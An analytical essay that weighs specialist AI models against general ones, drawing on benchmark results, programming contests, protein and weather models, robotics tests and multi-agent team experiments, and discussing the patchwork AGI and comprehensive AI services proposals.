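Which of two learners is faster can depend on how we average their performance across tasks. Suppose one learner needs 1 hour for a first task and 100 hours for a second, while another needs 10 hours and 20 hours. The average time is 50.5 hours for the first learner and 15 for the second, so the second seems faster. If we average their speeds instead, the first learner manages 0.505 tasks per hour and the second 0.075, so the first seems faster.

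A system that learns quickly may also be limited to a narrow range of tasks. A program might pick up any new board game in a minute and be unable to learn anything else. Goldfeder and colleagues include the range of learnable tasks in adaptability in their introduction, but they leave it out of the measure. Speed also doesn't account for what a system knew at the start. A system whose training had already covered most of a task would seem to learn it almost instantly. Chollet handles this by dividing by priors as well as experience.

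*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar proposal and is more explicit about these choices. It defines adaptability relative to a stated range of tasks and asks whether a system can come close to the performance of hand-tuned specialists without any human tuning. A system that reached 95 per cent of their performance on a thousand tasks would count as an enormous achievement, even though the specialists did better on every task. The paper also warns that a large enough fixed model could learn the whole range of tasks during training and then not adapt at all.

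### Whether the proposal gives up generality

The new target doesn't require a system to have a wide range of skills, but it does require the ability to learn a wider range than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they object to calling it general and to using human intelligence as the benchmark. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports LeCun's similar, later view that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Many researchers would call a system general if it could solve every useful kind of problem this way, so LeCun was probably right that he and Hassabis disagreed largely about vocabulary.

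They may still disagree about whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues say that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. They reject a single best model or architecture and recommend combining specialised modules. Yet their definition describes a single system that can adapt to any task. Developers could satisfy both the definition and the recommendation by letting copies of one general learner specialise, which Leibo and colleagues also allow. If the specialists have nothing in common, it is unclear what would learn a task that none of them covers. The definition also doesn't require a system to keep its old skills, so a learner that forgot how to fold proteins while learning to fold laundry would still qualify.

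Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, without human labels. They also favour world models that predict a compact description of what will happen next rather than every pixel. One of their examples is Dreamer 4, the successor to the widely applicable DreamerV3, so the approach they prefer includes some very general algorithms.

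Their objection to language models is that errors accumulate as a model generates text one piece at a time. If each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, the chance of $n$ correct steps is $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$, this is 37 per cent after 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, which may not hold for a system that checks its work. The formula would also apply equally to narrow and broad language models, so it gives no reason to prefer specialists.

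### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. Researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the system. Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human knowledge of chess. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises designers to build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, not the ideas themselves. AXIOM, which starts with assumptions about objects, is the kind of design he warns against.

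Goldfeder and colleagues say they accept this lesson, because needing knowledge of a field is different from specialising in it. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

Sutton's examples support that distinction. Deep Blue used special hardware and played only chess, and the Go programs he praises applied general methods to a single game. His lesson is about how to build systems, and he does not claim in it that one trained system should do every job.

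Other parts of the paper fit less well with Sutton's warning. Goldfeder and colleagues say that adaptability calls for a model with "strong assumptions about the world". Sutton would not object if the system learned these assumptions from data, but his warning applies if designers supply them. The paper also recommends hierarchy and modules, which are ideas about how a mind should work.

The argument from finite energy has a related weakness because it compares systems with a fixed amount of energy. Sutton argues that researchers rely on built-in knowledge because they tend to treat computing power as constant. More computing power does not automatically favour a general learner, because specialists can use it too. But if a specialist leads because of its hand-made design, its lead may be temporary.

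Developments since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton's view. He praised vision networks that assumed little beyond convolution, and Ebtekar and colleagues observe that designs with weaker assumptions have largely replaced even these. Goldblum and colleagues describe a wider shift from separate methods for each task to a few shared architectures. However, developers can still use one architecture to train many narrow models, so these developments are clearer evidence for general methods than for a single general system.

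### Responses in 2026

The proposal seems to have received few published responses and no published test. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a column first published in Forbes, welcomes it as a much-needed change of direction for the industry. Wyder had told the columnist about the paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* summarises the argument without adding objections. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the paper only to support the point that evolution shaped how people learn, and they propose a theory to explain why general-purpose models succeed.

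Some researchers have kept generality as the goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI to mean a system with roughly the intelligence of a median person, and artificial superintelligence to mean one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks people care about. Systems that are superhuman in a single field, such as Google DeepMind's protein-folding and Go programs, do not count as superintelligence. The paper also says that current AI models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

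## Specialist and general AI models compared

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist model to outperform a general one at the specialist's task. Developers have compared the two kinds many times, but rarely with models built at the same time and on the same budget.

### The programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems worth 600 points in total, and contestants had ten hours to solve them, with up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered a specialist system called o1-ioi, which it describes in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

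OpenAI started from o1, a general "reasoning" model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for the contest:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points separately, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
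2. Have the model produce 256 test inputs, run the programs on them, and group the programs whose outputs all match.
3. Rank the groups by a learned score, with penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the weights on earlier olympiads.
4. Submit the best program from the best group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and drop a subtask once it is solved.

Programs that agree on every input are probably versions of the same solution, so grouping them saves submissions.

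The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written many good programs that the procedure failed to pick.

OpenAI later ran a more general successor, o3, on the same six problems, without splitting them into subtasks. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, which kept it within the normal submission limit. It scored 395.64. In training, o3 had learned to do some of what the engineers' procedure did. For example, it would write a simple but slow program to check the answers of its faster one.

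But o3 was also newer than o1, and OpenAI had trained it with much more computing power. The version tested on the olympiad problems had also been trained on more recent data. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of being general and being a stronger model. OpenAI could have separated them by tuning o3 for the contest in the same way, but it reported no such test. Its results on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, come closer to isolating what specialisation adds.

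| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. About three-quarters of that gain came from choosing among programs, and the rest came from extra training. The next general model then scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. This is the pattern Sutton's bitter lesson describes, in which specialisation helps a given model but a later general model overtakes it.

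Researchers have continued to specialise models anyway, which can help a laboratory that can't afford to train the next o3 get a lot out of the model it has. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to gold medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline for turning language models into contest programmers, from collecting problems to repeatedly refining answers.

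### Specialists made from general models

The specialist o1-ioi was a general model with extra training, and many of the best specialists now start this way. In November 2026 OpenAI tested its models on legal assignments in which an invented citation meant a score of zero on the main measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the general model GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's general model, Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. A version of Astra configured for lawyers did better still. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the Astra models, but the ranking is what we would expect if specialisation adds to general ability.

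Small specialists can also be cheaper to run. In 2024 the software company Predibase tuned ten small open models for 31 narrow tasks. It left each original model unchanged and trained a small set of extra numbers for each task. The tuned models beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average, and a single graphics processor could serve 25 of them at once because those 25 shared the same underlying model. General models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the 10-point lead is out of date, but the saving from running a small model on a simple, frequent job is more likely to last.

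In an early comparison in medicine, a general model outperformed a specialist one. Microsoft researchers in 2023 got GPT-4 to answer 90.2 per cent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. They used elaborate prompts instead of extra training, so GPT-4's result also depended on engineers' work.

### Proteins and weather

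Predicting the shapes of proteins is probably the best case for specialist models. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and the task is to work out its shape from the sequence. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 often came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Its designers gave it related sequences from other species, because positions that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. They also built in layers that keep the estimated relationships among any three amino acids consistent with one another. Little of this would help a system with unrelated tasks. A general chatbot asked for a protein's structure should run AlphaFold, as a biologist would.

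AlphaFold's later history is less favourable to specialist models. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, is a single model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it was far more accurate than leading tools made only to predict where drug molecules attach to proteins, and much more accurate than tools made for DNA and RNA.

Microsoft similarly trained one model, Aurora, published in 2025, on more than a million hours of varied data about the atmosphere and related systems, then tuned it separately to forecast weather, air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones. The tuned versions beat existing operational forecasts on most of the measures tested, using a small fraction of the computing power.

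AlphaFold 3 and Aurora are more specialised than a chatbot but more general than the tools they outperformed. In each case, the related tasks involve the same physics, so a model can benefit a lot from learning them together.

### When tasks help and when they interfere

Researchers have measured both the gains from training one model on several tasks and the losses from interference.

Training one model on data from many kinds of robot can work better than training a separate model for each. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of robotics laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained one model, RT-1-X, on a selection of them. On robots with little data of their own, RT-1-X had a success rate on average 50 per cent higher (for example, 60 per cent instead of 40) than the models the laboratories had developed for those robots. On robots with plenty of data, it did no better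 than a model trained on that robot alone. A much larger model trained on the pooled data did do better on those robots, which suggests that RT-1-X was too small to learn everything the data offered.

Training a model on more languages can also make it less accurate. Researchers at Facebook trained models of equal size on between 7 and 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, particularly for languages with little text. After that, each added language took up capacity the others needed. Overall accuracy was 71.8 per cent with 7 languages and 67.7 per cent with 100. The loss was smaller in larger models.

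Interference between tasks does less harm as the model grows, so a shared model that performs worse than specialists at one size may outperform them at a larger size. Because larger models cost more to run, small specialists can still be useful when the budget is tight.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are a way to add capacity without paying for all of it at every step. Some layers of the network contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small router scores the experts and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores:

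$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's internal representation of the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that expert. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token.

Mistral's researchers found no obvious pattern by subject in how Mixtral's router assigns text to its experts, although the name "expert" suggests specialists in fields such as biology or law. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in nearly the same proportions, and only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. For example, indentation in computer code tended to go to the same experts.

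Other models do show some division by subject. OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Its developers found that some experts handled far more than an equal share of the tokens from computer code or scientific papers.

Training methods may explain part of the difference. Idle experts waste hardware, so developers usually penalise a router for overusing a few of them. If the penalty applies to each small batch of text, the router has to spread a batch made up mostly of mathematics across all the experts, so none of them can specialise in mathematics. In 2025 researchers at Alibaba found that balancing the load over much larger batches made the experts specialise more by subject and improved the model's scores.

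A mixture-of-experts model learns its experts and router together, and no expert can produce an answer without the rest of the network. This is role specialisation within a single general learner, and the experts' roles need not match academic subjects.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, as people do on mental tests. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories correlate nearly as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

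Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component, which gives positive weight to every benchmark, captures about half of the variation in scores. Models score high on a second, much weaker component if they are good at operating software by themselves but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

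Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to develop each one separately. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

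Computing power could produce a large common component even if the skills were unrelated. Suppose that spending more on training raises every score, and that differences in spending add a variance of 4 to each score while factors specific to each benchmark add 1. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. With five benchmarks, the formula used earlier for mental tests gives a common component of (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84 per cent of the variation. Among models trained on the same budget, the correlation would be zero. Epoch AI warns that capability rises with training compute and release date, so benchmarks that cover models from many years will tend to correlate with one another.

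Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to correct for release date. Among 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks, one component explained 90 per cent of the variation. When he removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77 per cent, so the common factor reflects more than newer models being better. But release date is only a rough substitute for spending, since developers often release a large model and a cheap one together. Differences in spending could still explain much of the 77 per cent.

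Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised despite the common factor. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released in the year up to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that the second group contained just four models, too few to establish a trend.

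His other evidence is that after he removed the common factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The negative average is not evidence that models trade one skill for another, because removing the factor would produce a value close to that anyway. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, and if they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive may be more informative. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with short coding tasks.

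Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. One analysis found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models. A LessWrong post, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, notes that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which makes it awkward to put people and AI on one scale. It proposes four skill axes instead.

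### Frontier models in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general model that outperforms most earlier systems on many tasks. At launch, it led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

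GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 per cent. The score is hard to reconcile with arguments that general models must stay mediocre in every field.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's benchmark series, is closer to a test of learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

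| Harness | What it lets the model keep between moves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its internal reasoning, using OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The Standard score is the one to use when comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this score cost $26,000 to produce. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. The model was the same both times, but like Otto with his notebook, it performed far better when its surroundings helped it remember. A low score may therefore reflect poor memory support as much as poor learning.

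Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports ARC Prize's view that the 99.9 per cent result does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July, before Astra's release, in which models try to get better at a complex board game by playing it. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. A model that figures out a small game within a few minutes may still fail to improve at a long one.

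Models also find professional work harder than the headline benchmarks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best scored 12 per cent. OpenAI introduced a newer frontier model in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch AI tried this model and five others on tasks from its own office, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two topped its index, which suggests that a broad set of benchmarks can still miss much of what a job involves.

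### Robots

Most recently, general models have begun to compete with specialists at physical work. RoboDojo tests robot-control models on 42 simulated tasks, and Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly held first place, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2, two models built specifically to control robots.

The scores on individual tasks are more mixed. Astra excelled at tasks that called for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The strongest specialists had the opposite strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at might have put another model first, so here too the ranking depends on how much weight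 each kind of task gets.

Speed and size also favour the specialists. Astra paused for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and was far too large to run on board a robot. One researcher interviewed by Understanding Robots thought a single large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement, but another expected robots to need a small local model anyway, since the internet connection might fail.

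General models do better than specialists when a job has many steps. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* describes LADDER, a test developed by the chip company NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. A leading specialist could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row. The best general models completed about a third of the jobs that took eight to ten actions. If each action in a nine-step job had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 89 per cent (0.885⁹ ≈ 1/3). Some of the general models cost more than $6 per completed task.

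Two tests from late November 2026 show how limited even the newest models were. The first gave nine general models control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial jobs, with five practice runs for each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model could steer the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

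The other test, Robots' Last Exam, used 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. When models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. When they controlled a realistic simulated robot with two arms, all nine models failed at all 16, according to the Vietnamese news report *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. But Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks tested separately, so part of the difficulty was combining the steps.

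As at the programming olympiad, engineering around the model can make a large difference. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, first with the original control software and then with tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original software and in all 10 with the new tools, while the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

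## Patchwork AGI: general ability from a network of agents

The experiment with robot arms showed that better tools can make a model more capable without changing the model. Several agents with different tools might therefore do together what none of them could do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first arrive this way. They call it patchwork AGI, meaning a network that can do all the tasks people routinely do, although no single agent in it can do them all. They don't claim this must happen, but they want researchers to prepare for it because most safety methods assume a single powerful system.

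### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the job and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in those figures, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. They say the group can do financial analysis, although none of its members can.

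These agents differ mainly in their tools, but agents can also differ in their scaffolding, the software and instructions that guide a model through a job. Scaffolding for accountancy may make a model better at accounts and worse at other work.

Agents also need a standard way to find and message one another. If connecting them stays difficult, general ability will emerge later, because the network will have few links. If connecting them becomes almost effortless, a better orchestrator could suddenly combine existing skills. The network might also include people hired for narrow jobs or physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals.

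A network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. One proposed sign is that the network routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. The financial report example covers only one field, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it can produce general ability.

Part of their case is that no single model comes close to AGI. They cite models that reason at PhD level but also make trivial mistakes, and they say most models cannot complete software tasks longer than three hours. The general models of late 2026 are much stronger, which weakens this argument, though the newest still fall short at office work and robotics.

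### Cheap specialists and AI services

The economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests a day. A frontier model costs $1 per request, while a specialist model costs 5 cents and can handle 900 of them. Sending everything to the frontier model costs $1,000. Sending it only the 100 hard requests and the rest to the specialist costs $145, so the company has a strong reason to use both.

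Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce a large market of specialised agents. They describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in such a market, not as an entity. But the company in the example still needs the frontier model for hard requests, so low prices explain why specialists would exist alongside a general model, but not why general ability would come from them.

An earlier source of the idea is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a limited task. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

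A fixed set of AI services would have broad skills but could not learn anything new. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. When no existing service can do a task, a system that trains other systems builds one that can. The first use is slow and resource-intensive because it includes the training, but later uses need few resources. If this fails, a broader research service can use more resources to search for new designs and data. Drexler (2019) writes in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the C (comprehensive) in CAIS "does the work of" the G (general) in AGI.

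Because some of its services develop others, Drexler's collection of AI services has a breadth of learning that a patchwork of finished agents lacks. That breadth is concentrated in the services that do the developing. Drexler expects these to delegate to narrower services, so no single component would need to be a general learner, but he does not show that no component would become one.

Drexler's services need not have narrow knowledge either. His main example is a translation system that might draw on history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but still do nothing except translate. He mainly objects to the assumption that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent with its own goals. Friston and colleagues also expect general ability to come from a network, but they argue from the physics of self-organising systems, while Drexler argues from how engineers build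 software.

### A mathematical argument for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that a team of specialists learns far more efficiently than a single model. They describe each input as a list of $D$ numbers, but assume that the inputs for any one task lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, $d$. For example, it takes three numbers to describe a bead's position in a room, but if the bead is on a bent wire, one number is enough to give its distance along the wire.

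Their first argument is about interference. If $K$ tasks call for different parameter settings, a single model has to compromise, and its extra error is about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{mono}} - \theta_k \rVert_{H_k}^2.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the share of the work that belongs to task $k$, $\theta_k$ is the best setting for that task alone, and $\theta_{\text{mono}}$ is the compromise setting. The subscript $H_k$ means that deviations from $\theta_k$ count more when the task's error rises steeply around it.

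The formula assumes that each task has a single best setting in its neighbourhood. But large networks usually have many settings that work equally well for a task, and one of them may suit every task. The next part of the argument even assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data exactly, and therefore without compromise between tasks.

The second argument is about how much data each design needs. With $N$ examples, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

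$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D}, \qquad \text{team: } K\,N^{-1/d}.$$

Suppose there are 10 tasks, with $D = 20$, $d = 4$ and a target error of 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the single model needs $10^{20}$ examples and the team needs $10^{8}$, a trillion times fewer.

The gap is so large because the first formula assumes the single model must learn the whole 20-dimensional space, even though the paper defines all the inputs as lying on the smaller surfaces. A single program could answer each question by copying the answer to the most similar example it has seen. If two tasks lie on separate wires, each a metre long, then 1,000 evenly spaced examples on each wire put every new input within about half a millimetre of an old one, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The program needs no specialists and doesn't have to be told that there are two tasks.

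The variety of the tasks matters too. The strongest version of the result assumes that tasks have nothing in common. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues let a fraction $\gamma$ of each task's dimensions be common to all tasks. The team's need for data, relative to the single model's, is then proportional to

$$K^{d}\,\varepsilon^{(1-\gamma)(D-d)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. They say that the team keeps its advantage unless the overlap is complete. With the numbers above, though, the advantage disappears much sooner:

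| Overlap between tasks | Data the team needs, compared with the single model |
|---|---|
| None | a trillionth |
| 50% | a ten-thousandth |
| 75% | the same amount |
| 90% | about 250 times as much |

A smaller target error moves the break-even point closer to complete overlap, so the claim is true for extremely small errors but not in general.

### Routing errors and division inside one model

A team also has to send each task to the right agent. Liao and colleagues first assume that it always does, then estimate the expected damage from mistakes as the chance of a wrong choice times the damage it causes. For a router that is a neural network, this chance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K/N_r}$, where $K$ is the number of agents and $N_r$ is the number of examples used to train the router. With 100,000 examples and a constant factor of 1, the chance is 1 per cent for 10 agents and 10 per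 cent for 1,000. A router based on decision trees works better with large numbers of agents.

The paper concludes that there is a best number of agents, at which the gains from specialisation balance the routing errors, but its printed formula does not produce this balance. The term $KC/N^{1/d}$, where $K$ is the number of agents and $C$ is a constant, should shrink as agents are added, but it grows. More agents help only if dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler.

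Errors can also build up when agents work in sequence, as they can when one model writes a long answer. Liao and colleagues recommend placing checks after long chains and before critical decisions.

The more basic problem is that a single model can divide work internally. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models, which work this way, fit their analysis of routing, so one such model would also have the efficiency they claim for a team. They reply that separate agents can reason over many steps, use tools and connect in more complicated ways. But a single model can also reason over many steps and use tools. Even if the mathematics were sound, it would support dividing work but would not show that the parts should be separate agents.

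### Measured performance of teams

Experiments are more informative than these bounds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in 2025. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

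There were four kinds of team. Independent agents worked without contact, and the system joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two. The table gives average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
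|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3 per cent. The independent agents did worst, with an average success rate of 37.0 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single agent.

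The large gain came in financial analysis, where the teams worked much like the one in the DeepMind example. One agent studied news and regulation, another studied the company's filings, and a third studied its operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to follow its leads one after another and did not search widely enough.

Crafting in Minecraft has few parts that agents can do at the same time. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, though only the crafting job was necessary. The messages between them used computation that a single agent could have spent on the task. Similarly, in Overcooked, the gain from a second cook depended on how much of the work could be done in parallel.

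Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, yet decentralised teams still did slightly better, though the other kinds of team did worse. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. With only six types of task, the effect of a strong single agent is hard to separate from the effect of work that is hard to divide.

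Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they leave each team member with less computation than a single agent would have. A team might do better than it did here if a company were willing to spend ten times as much.

Bigger teams also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents and found that one of Google's weaker models did best in teams of seven, while a stronger one often stopped improving sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. Token use does not show whether larger teams built better applications. Neither result rules out general ability emerging from a network of thousands of agents, but both count against expecting it to emerge just from adding more.

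### Copies of one general model

The agents in a patchwork may not be specialists. Tomašev and colleagues note that they "may be copies or instances of a single base model", and consider this an advantage because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals.

If the four agents that wrote the financial report were copies of the same model, B could search and D could run code only because somebody gave them different tools. One copy with all the tools could attempt the whole report alone. The team might still do it better or faster, but each member would be a general learner assigned a specialised role, with no specialised ability.

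The experiments mostly tested teams of agents with the same abilities. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the members of a standard team ran on the same model with different instructions. The 81 per cent gain in financial analysis therefore shows how much dividing the work can help such a team. It does not meet the strict test for patchwork AGI, because the single agent could already do a third of the tasks.

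Kim and colleagues tested mixing models on a small scale, with 13 teams doing web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the strong model alone. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Among Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator directing strong agents scored 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a team of strong models.

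These teams mixed general models, mostly stronger or weaker versions from the same company. A fairer test of the patchwork hypothesis would combine models with abilities the others lack, such as a protein predictor, a weather model and a language model. Such a team can do things that no member can do alone. But the language model would probably have to interpret the request, choose the tools and explain the results, so much of the team's breadth would still come from one general member.

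### Whether a single system comes first

Tomašev and colleagues accept that AGI may arrive as a single entity. One reason to expect this is that an orchestrator needs broad abilities. It has to understand something about every part of an unfamiliar job to divide it up, choose agents for it and judge their work, so an orchestrator good enough to run a patchwork AGI might be close to AGI already.

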